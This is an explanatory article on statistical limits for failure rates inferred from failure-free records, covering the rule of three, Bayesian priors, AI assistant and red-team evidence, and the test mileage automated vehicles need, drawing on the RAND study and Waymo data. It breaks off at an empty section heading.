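# Bayesian reliability claims from failure-free operation of AI systems

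## How large can a failure rate be when no failure has been seen?

A reliability claim is a statement about how often a system will fail in future use. For a system that works well, the main evidence is often a failure-free record of n past trials in which nobody observed a failure. The trials may be requests to a chatbot, trips by an automated vehicle, or simulated emergencies used to test a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. Classical statistics uses this record alone to put an upper limit on the failure rate. Bayesian statistics combines the record with what an assessor believed before seeing it, and gives a probability that the failure rate is below a stated value. Engineers have long used both methods on conventional safety-critical software, and researchers now apply them to AI systems.

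Suppose an AI assistant that answers billing questions has handled 10,000 requests without a serious error. Its observed failure frequency is zero, but that is a poor estimate of its future failure rate. The frequency would also have been zero after ten error-free requests, so it doesn't reflect how many requests have been observed. An assistant that makes a serious error once in every 20,000 requests on average still has a 61% chance of completing 10,000 without one. At a million requests a day, it would make about 50 serious errors daily.

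The textbook margin of error is a multiple of the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed failure frequency in n trials, so when p is zero the margin is also zero and cannot show how uncertain the estimate is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, note this breakdown and add that a frequency of zero indicates a low probability without implying a probability of zero. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, call 0/n inaccurate and uninformative for decision-makers. A more useful question is how high a failure rate the assistant could have and still have produced this record. Answering it requires a definition of a trial and a model of how failures arise.

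### Demands, profiles and independent trials

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. Demands on reactor software are easy to tell apart, but for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the assessor has to choose what counts as one. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, observes that one prompt and its response may count as a demand in a narrow classification service, whereas resolving a billing dispute can take several turns. The assessor must then decide how to count a conversation that the customer abandons or that the assistant hands to a human. The choice of demand determines n, since 10,000 messages might amount to only 2,000 disputes.

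The failure probability, x, is the unknown chance that the system fails on one demand. For systems that run continuously, the corresponding quantity is a failure rate per hour or per mile. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, makes the same distinction. As *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains, the standard's requirements concern the average probability of dangerous failure for safety functions that act on rare demands, and the average frequency of dangerous failure for those that act often or all the time.

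It may seem odd to speak of probability here at all. Conventional software does not wear out, and a fixed program in a fixed state will do the same thing with the same input every time. Zhao traces the uncertainty to two places: the assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive. The frequencies with which they arrive make up the operational profile, the distribution of situations and inputs that the system meets in use. If P(d) is the probability that demand d comes up, and F(d) is 1 when the system fails on d and 0 when it does not, then

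x = Σ P(d) · F(d), summed over all possible demands.

The failure rate x depends on both the system and how it is used, so the same system can have several values of x. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the first test and the rest from the second would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be about 41%.

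For the same reason, a count of known bugs is a poor guide to x. Zhao reports that in Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A suite of deliberately hard test cases may be excellent for finding faults and still give no estimate of x, because the cases appear in the suite at different frequencies than in use. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* makes the stronger claim that direct measurement always requires observing the system in an operational environment.

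The simplest model treats each demand as an independent draw from one unchanging profile, with x constant throughout. These draws are Bernoulli trials, like tosses of a biased coin. The counterpart for continuous operation is the Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour or mile, however long the system has gone without one. The chance of no failure in t hours or miles is then e^(−λt).

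### The rule of three

Under this model a single demand passes without failure with probability 1 − x. Because the demands are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of a clean record over n demands is

(1 − x)ⁿ.

The larger x is, the smaller this chance becomes. Now look for the value of x at which a clean record would have been only a 5% event:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the n-th root of both sides gives the exact answer:

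x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The approximation comes from taking natural logarithms instead, which gives n · ln(1 − x) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When x is small, ln(1 − x) is very nearly −x, so

x ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which gives 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300, for the assistant with 10,000 clean requests. If x were any higher, the record would have had less than a 5% chance of being clean. For continuous operation, the equation e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/t without approximation. After a million miles without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is therefore about three per million miles at the same level of confidence.

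The number three is −ln 0.05, rounded. For an error probability α other than 5%, an assessor replaces it with −ln α, which is 4.61 for 99% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a short commentary on early clinical trials, recommends the general formula because it allows a choice of confidence level. Two-sided 95% intervals use a constant of 3.69 because they set aside 2.5% for each end, although with no failures the lower end is zero and its 2.5% is unused.

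| Failure-free trials (n) | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact, 95% one-sided | Exact, 95% two-sided (upper end) | Exact, 99% one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 30.8% | 36.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.62% | 4.50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02995% | 0.0369% | 0.0460% |

At the one-sided 95% level, the approximation is always higher than the exact bound, so the error never makes the system look more reliable. The gap is half a percentage point at 30 trials and negligible at 10,000. The confidence level matters far more, because going from 95% to 99% raises the bound by about half when there are many trials.

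### How many trials a test needs

The formula also works in reverse. Let b be the claimed bound, the value that the assessor wants to say x does not exceed. The test then needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b), or roughly 3/b,

trials without a failure. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 of them and a bound of 1 in a million takes just under three million. At 99% confidence the figures are 4,603 and about 4.6 million.

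Recent work on AI evaluation uses the same arithmetic. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and cautions that "a bound is not a measurement". *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure of 2,995 for software that reads financial documents, where each trial is a critical field in a document. Zhao gives a hypothetical rule for accepting a customer-support model, under which the 95% upper bound on the rate of seriously faulty conversations must be below 2.5%. Meeting it would take 119 representative conversations without such a fault, which a few reviewers could check in an afternoon. The safety software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had to meet a stricter target, 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, and its assessors ran 5,000 simulated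 demands. A bound ten times tighter requires about ten times as many trials, so claims about deaths per mile in automated vehicles require hundreds of millions of miles of test driving.

These figures assume that the test produces no failures, but even a good system can easily fail during the test. Suppose the true failure probability is 1 in 2,000, half the bound of 1 in 1,000 that the developer hopes to show. The system then has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a failure probability of about 1 in 28,000. A developer who plans on a failure-free test therefore needs a system far better than the claim, and usually some reason to believe it is that good before the test begins.

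### Origins in medicine

The rule of three became widely known through a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. Winkler and colleagues revisit the article's main example, which concerns contrast agents, substances given to patients to make tissue show up on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. Even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the report is almost no evidence that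 the new agent is safer.

It is less clear whether Hanley and Lippman-Hand invented the rule. Quigley and colleagues credit them, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, reports that the rule appeared in the medical literature as early as 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to well-known published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb, but the rule gave upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranging from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They argued that, given such limits, it was premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole surgery the method of choice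 on the strength of one study. They also checked the approximation for 20 patients, where it gives 15% and the exact limit is 14%.

Drug regulators also use the rule for side effects that were not recorded in trials and appeared only after the medicine went on sale. The drug-safety review notes that this can make a side effect's official frequency higher than its true frequency. If a trial had 300 patients, the rule gives every unseen effect a frequency of "up to 1%", however rare the effect is.

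It is a mistake to treat the upper limit on a failure rate as an estimate of that rate. When a single best guess is needed, Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n), where n is the number of failure-free requests. This approximates the value that minimises the largest expected error. For an assistant with 10,000 failure-free requests, the estimate is 1 in 25,000, while the upper limit is 1 in 3,300.

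Winkler and colleagues describe the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. How worried her parents should have been depended on how often the test gives false alarms, and none had yet occurred. If the false-alarm rate is set at the rule-of-three limit, the probability that Casey had the disorder is below 2%. With the authors' own estimate of 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%. The higher false-alarm rate looks cautious, but it was the less cautious choice for Casey because it made the disorder seem less likely.

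### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over many uses. If assessors apply it to many systems, including those that fail during the test (which need a different formula), the bound will be at or above the true x at least 95% of the time, whatever the true values are. For a single failure-free record, the level means only that a failure rate equal to the bound would have had about a 5% chance of producing no failures. Quigley and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards without a cardiac arrest. The rule gives an upper limit of 3% because, at that risk, the chance of seeing no arrests in 100 patients is about 5%.

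The 5% is the probability of the record given a certain value of x, so it does not follow that the risk is below 3% with probability 95%. A hospital manager or an AI developer wants to know the probability of x given the record, which also depends on how plausible the various values of x were to begin with. Classical statistics does not assign such plausibilities, because it treats x as a fixed unknown, about which probability statements make no sense.

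### Bayes' theorem

Bayesian statistics does assign them. The prior is the distribution of belief about x before the record, and the posterior is the distribution after it. Bayes' theorem connects the two. For any hypothesis H about the system,

P(H given the record) = P(H) · P(record given H) / P(record),

where P(record) is the average chance of the record over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior probability.

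Two hypotheses are enough to show how it works. Suppose the billing assistant is either good, with x = 1 in 100,000, or poor, with x = 1 in 2,500. A good assistant completes 10,000 requests without a serious error with probability 0.905, a poor one with probability 0.018. An assessor who thought the two equally likely now calculates

P(poor given the record) = (0.5 × 0.018) / (0.5 × 0.018 + 0.5 × 0.905) ≈ 0.02.

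The probability that the assistant is poor has dropped from 50% to 2%. An assessor who knows that nine in ten assistants built this way are poor would, from the same record, put the probability at 15%. If 99 in 100 were poor, it would be 67%.

The classical bound at 95% confidence is 1 in 3,300 in all three cases, and the poor assistant's failure rate is above it. The posterior confidence is the probability, given the record, that x is at most b. It is 98% for the first assessor, 85% for the second and 33% for the third. None of them has made a mistake; the third assessor's figure is low because they assumed at the start that poor systems were so common that the few with a lucky failure-free run would still outnumber the good ones.

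The calculation is shorter with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the record under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this form to work out how strong the evidence from a clean result is in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. In one of Kaur's examples, the two hypotheses are a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of half that, and a benchmark of 520 prompts provokes no harm. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. At rates ten times higher, 1% against 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold. Safety benchmarks can therefore settle questions about common harms but almost none about rare ones, so the claim Kaur sets out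 to refute, that they are close to worthless, is too sweeping.

Kaur also shows that a single test can provide strong evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts in the example with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If an attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate. These percentages are illustrative, and a real argument of this kind would have to justify both. The result also only helps the tester judge which of the two kinds of model is being tested. It does not bound the failure probability in ordinary use unless the tester can show how that probability is related to the kind of model.

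Real priors spread over every value of x between 0 and 1. If the spread is even, the posterior 95% limit is about 3/(n + 1). For the 167 patients given the new contrast agent, this differs from the classical limit only in the fourth decimal place. The coincidence probably encourages people to read a confidence level as a probability, but other common priors give very different limits.

### When the bound holds

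All the calculations so far rest on the model of independent trials with a constant x. To carry over to future use, they need the following to be true:

- The system that will run is the same one that produced the record.
- The trials came from the operational profile that the system will meet.
- No trial influenced another or shared a cause of failure with it.
- Every failure that occurred came to somebody's notice.
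- Nobody chose the length of the test after seeing the results.

Most of these assumptions are doubtful for AI services. Providers replace models, users change their habits, and requests in one conversation depend on each other, so 10,000 requests may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. Failures can also go unnoticed, which is an old problem in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool clinical studies, advises them to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse events when a study reports none, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Similarly, if nobody checked how an assistant handled 10,000 requests, a lack of complaints does not show that it never failed.

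The condition about the length of the test is easy to break without noticing, because developers are tempted to restart the count after a failure. Suppose a system fails on average once in 500 demands, and its developers restart the count after each failure until they have 2,995 clean demands in a row. They will eventually succeed, after about 200,000 demands on average. An assessor shown only that final run would accept a bound of 1 in 1,000, which is half the true failure probability.

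Developers can check the tally as often as they like without weakening the bound, provided that they count from the first demand and that a single failure ends the attempt. Under those rules, they can announce too low a bound only if the system runs without failure for so long that the chance of such a run is at most 5%. Tests that continue after a failure need other methods. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an "anytime-valid" bound, which holds whenever the tester decides to stop, to limit the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. It compares this with a bound that is valid only at a moment fixed in advance, and with a version of that bound that divides the permitted error among 3,000 successive looks. For a system with no failures in n demands, that division would raise the 95% upper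 bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 11/n.

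## Why would automated vehicles need hundreds of millions of test miles?

By the rule of three, a failure-free test has to be about three times as long as the average gap between failures at the claimed bound. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this rate as the benchmark for automated vehicles and calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the report, which later writers usually call the RAND study.

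At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with a death. Human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over the same distance, so the absence of deaths showed almost nothing. The 95% upper limit on the fleet's death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

### Matching the human death rate

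Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of a death. At the human rate, the exact formula for the length of a failure-free test gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

The distance is 423 million miles at 99% confidence and 64 million at 50%, a level that the car industry sometimes accepts for components.

They imagine a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million. A single death along the way would end the failure-free record. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of finishing without one, and even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance.

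### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

Once deaths have occurred, the natural estimate of the death rate is the number of deaths divided by the miles driven. Its precision depends on the number of deaths. If a fleet has x deaths, chance alone makes that count vary by about √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is 1.96/√x. To bring the margin down to 20%, the fleet must have

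x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

Human drivers would average 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which the imaginary fleet would need 400 years to drive. That distance is 32 times the 275 million miles needed for a death-free test, because human drivers would average only three deaths in the shorter distance. Narrowing the margin to 5% would require observing more than 1,500 deaths, which would take 141 billion miles at the human rate.

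Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers is harder still if the improvement is small. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the fleet 43. The one-sided 95% margin on a count of 43 is 1.645 × √43, or about 11, which only just covers the gap. Since the fleet would have more than its average number of deaths about half the time, a test of this length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. For a better chance, Kalra and Paddock use

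n = λ · ((1.645 + z) / (h − λ))²,

where h is the human death rate, λ is the fleet's, and z is 0.842 for an 80% chance of success. The answer is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to show. For a fleet 5% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 215 billion miles, and the 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years.

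Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, and the distances shrink in proportion.

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from a failure-free record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
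| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11.3 billion (518 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

All these mileages follow from the formulas, but the report has a slip in its account of unreported crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, which would imply 475 crashes in total for every 190 reported. They instead give a total of 382, which implies that about half go unreported. The 60% probably refers only to crashes that damage property but injure no one.

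The formula for showing an improvement also gives too short a distance when the improvement is large. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even if nobody dies. The formula approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 failures. With exact Poisson probabilities, the distance is about 580 million miles, and the fleet passes if it has no more than two deaths. A fleet that is modestly safer than human drivers therefore needs billions of miles to show an improvement, but a much safer fleet could do so in hundreds of millions.

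Kalra and Paddock also consider their figures optimistic because they assume the human death rate is known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. By the time a test fleet had matched the 2013 rate, the human rate might well be lower still.

### Targets per hour

Aviation had met the same problem earlier. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could not establish failure rates near one in a billion hours, the level required of the most critical aircraft systems. A failure-free test at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours, or 342 years with 1,000 copies of the system running around the clock. Researchers in the early 1990s called such requirements "ultra-high reliability", and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that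 automated vehicles belong in the same class. They mention goals of making the vehicles 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Showing that the vehicles match human drivers would take only 69 million death-free miles, provided that the assessor had strong grounds for confidence before the test.

A regulator could also limit deaths per hour for road vehicles. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about one in 3.7 million hours, and showing that automated vehicles match it takes 11 million hours without a death. Showing that they meet a limit of one death in 10 million hours would take 30 million death-free hours, or 34 years with the imaginary fleet. An hourly limit allows slow vehicles more deaths per mile than fast ones, so converting between hourly and per-mile limits requires the average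 speed.

### What driverless cars have recorded since

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost as far as RAND's imaginary fleet would drive in 12.5 years. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so its cars now cover the imaginary fleet's annual distance in less than six weeks. Even at this pace, 11.3 billion miles would take about 54 years.

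For injuries, Waymo's fleet has passed both of RAND's larger thresholds, 125 million miles for a precise estimate and 161 million for showing a 20% improvement. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. At that rate, the fleet would have had about 180 such crashes, enough for a margin of error of roughly 15%. Crashes causing serious injury or death are down 95%, from an expected 58 or so to about three. The rate is uncertain with so few events, but the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which is still far below 58.

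Because of those crashes, Waymo no longer has a failure-free record for injuries, so the 3.9 million miles in the table don't apply to it. Its evidence is a low measured injury rate with a margin of error. The same is true of crashes in general, and Waymo has also driven well over RAND's 51 and 65 million miles for those.

Waymo's own researchers have published comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the types of crashes that automated driving systems have, summarises two of them, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

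Independent researchers have since reached similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. A count of 64 crashes has a margin of error of about 25%, which falls short of RAND's standard of precision but is too small to explain the overall difference from human drivers.

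At its recent pace, Waymo will have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but its record includes deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to federal data reported by the Arizona Daily Star. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News (2026). Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but a fair comparison has to include both because the human benchmark counts every death regardless of fault. Showing with 95% confidence that Waymo at least matches RAND's human rate takes about 435 million miles with one death on record and about 580 million with two. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate and acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

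The new data also don't contradict RAND's main conclusion, because Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could prove a vehicle safe before its release. Waymo collected these miles after putting driverless cars on public roads. The company says it decides whether to release new software on other grounds, including simulation and a formal safety argument, and uses the road record as a later check. Its total also combines miles from many software versions, so the latest version has a much shorter record.

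### Counting crashes instead of deaths

An obvious reply to RAND is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list thread about the study, Bishop (2016) suggested that the number of crashes might be the important measure. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and would still do so in driverless cars. He read a requirement of 1 million miles off RAND's graph, a distance 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. RAND's table gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, and including estimated unreported crashes would lower that to about 0.8 million.

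Thomas (2016) replied that those miles would have to be "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles. In reliability statistics, this means the test must use the operational profile behind the benchmark. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% below its local human benchmark but only 13% below RAND's national figure of 0.77 injuries per million miles, mostly because the benchmarks differ. Waymo restricts its human data to the areas and types of road where its cars drive, weights them by where in each area the cars go, and adjusts for unreported injury crashes. Its benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a single national average would be a poor standard for either city.

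RAND's benchmark for human drivers also counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, which makes it too low to compare with an automated fleet's crash rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. An automated fleet records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the human rate should count every crashed vehicle too. Waymo puts the national rates at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. RAND's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles matches the first rate, so a fleet whose cars crashed exactly as often as human-driven ones would look about 70% worse than the benchmark.

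Some differences in conditions remain after these adjustments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that IIHS studied, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's cities also have little snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about winter driving elsewhere. The cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. That probably explains only a small part of the reduction, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%.

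Even under equal conditions, a crash rate is only half of what an assessor needs in order to estimate a death rate:

death rate = crash rate × average number of deaths per crash.

In RAND's data on human drivers, there is one death for every 174 reported crashes. If automated cars had that ratio or a lower one, 1.6 million miles without a crash would support the same claim about deaths as 275 million miles without a death. So the assessor has to show that automated cars' crashes are, on average, no deadlier than human drivers' crashes, and that both counts include the same kinds of crash.

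Bishop's point about seat belts and airbags supports part of this, but they don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, and deaths per crash also depend on speed and on how the vehicles collide. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, it makes up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. In Waymo's figures, intersection collisions between vehicles make up 39% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and 8% of Waymo's, while front-to-rear collisions make up about a sixth of the benchmark and almost half of Waymo's. The other driver was probably the one behind in many of Waymo's front-to-rear collisions, because the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

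With such a different mix, we have no good reason to expect the human ratio of deaths to crashes to carry over. So far the change looks favourable. About 2% of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death, compared with about 6% in the human benchmark, though the 2% is based on about three crashes.

A rare fault could also kill people without noticeably raising the crash rate. For example, a fleet could have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer deaths from them, but also have a software fault that kills one person every 50 million miles. Its total death rate would be about 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. In a record like the one IIHS studied, the fault would add one crash to 64. An assessor who wants to rely on the crash rate therefore needs other evidence against faults of this kind.

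Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. Until a change in 2025, federal rules required companies to report far smaller incidents than most drivers would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. According to IIHS, the damage thresholds are now closer to those for human drivers, but companies are still more likely than drivers to report every crash that meets them. After removing duplicates and other unsuitable reports from 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies were serious enough for a police report. In 41% of the Waymo collisions for which Waymo estimates the impact, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Minor collisions like these happen often enough for their rate to be measured quickly, but they provide little information about fatal crashes.

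Insurance claims avoid some of these differences in reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with newer human-driven cars that had modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The age of the human drivers' cars is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but a reduction in claims doesn't establish a similar reduction in deaths.

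Serious injuries are a better substitute than minor crashes because they are closer to deaths in severity. The category must include deaths, as Waymo's does. Otherwise, a car that killed people in crashes where a human driver would have injured them would appear safer. These crashes are still common enough to test for. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, a fleet could show that it matches human drivers by driving about 14 million miles without a serious injury or death. That is nine times the distance needed for reported crashes, but about a twentieth of the distance needed for deaths.

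### Counting disengagements

Another common event in test cars with a human supervisor is the disengagement, in which the supervisor takes over control. This may happen because the car's systems detect a problem or because the supervisor decides to step in. Disengagements are much more frequent than serious accidents, and California has published companies' reports of them, so researchers have been able to track their rate over time. Many are near misses that help engineers find faults. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless reject the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, for two main reasons.

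The rate at which supervisors take over depends on the supervisor as well as the car. A nervous supervisor may take over when there is no danger, or because the ride is uncomfortable. An inattentive one may miss a dangerous moment that ends harmlessly by luck, so nobody records it. As the car improves, supervisors may trust it more and watch it less closely, so they may intervene less often even when they should. The rate can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Zhao and colleagues also warn that judging companies by this rate would encourage them to lower it rather than improve the car. Once a company removes the supervisor, there are no more takeovers to count, although this is when the public most needs to know how the car behaves.

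They also object to extrapolating from a falling failure rate. In earlier work, they fitted reliability growth models, which forecast future failures from the times of past ones, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, and found the forecasts useful for planning road tests. But a rate can fall over many software updates even if some updates make the car worse. Suppose disengagements have dropped from one every 1,000 miles to one every 20,000, and the latest update then raises the rate to one every 2,000. A model fitted to the earlier data will keep predicting about one every 20,000 miles until new failures occur. If the fault causes fatal crashes, a death could be the first evidence that the prediction is wrong.

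Zhao and colleagues suggest that forecasts from past trends might still help an assessor form a prior belief about the failure rate. The forecasts would have to cover dangerous situations, with unnecessary interventions removed and missed hazards added. They would also need a history of being right about 99% of the time when they claimed 99% confidence, and researchers have rarely tested reliability growth models at such high confidence levels.

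## How much does the answer depend on the prior?

Suppose the billing assistant has handled a million requests without a serious error. The probability of such a record is 0.905 if the assistant's failure probability x is 1 in 10 million, and 0.999 if x is 1 in a billion. An assessor who initially thought these two values equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 52.5%. The record barely helps the assessor choose between them, even though at a million requests a day the higher value means a serious error about every ten days and the lower one about every three years. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 23 million requests without a serious error.

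The same record is strong evidence against high failure rates. If x were 1 in 100,000, the chance of a million clean requests would be about 1 in 22,000. In general, n clean trials nearly rule out values of x far above 1/n but barely change beliefs about values far below 1/n. An assessor who claims a failure rate much lower than 1/n must therefore get most of their confidence from the prior.

### How a clean record changes a Beta prior

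Assessors often describe their beliefs about x with a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, here called a and d. Its density is proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(d−1).

Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the chance of the record, (1 − x)ⁿ. The product is proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(d+n−1),

which is another Beta distribution. So Beta(a, d) becomes Beta(a, d + n), and its mean falls from a/(a + d) to a/(a + d + n). If r of the n trials had failed, the result would be Beta(a + r, d + n − r). Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + d trials.

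A clean record adds to d and leaves a unchanged. The starting value of d soon stops mattering, since after a million clean requests a prior with d = 1,000 gives a limit only 0.1% lower than one with d = 1. The value of a matters however long the run lasts, because when n is large, the 95% limit on x is a constant divided by n, and the constant depends only on a. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, notes that with no observed events, the posterior limits relative to n depend only on the prior.

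The limit falls as n grows, but two assessors who chose different values of a will disagree by the same ratio after a billion failure-free trials as after a thousand. This is unusual, because with enough data most priors lead to nearly the same answer. Failures would bring their limits closer together. With a = 1, the limit is 56% higher than with a = ½ after no failures, but only 4% higher after ten.

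### Common priors applied to one record

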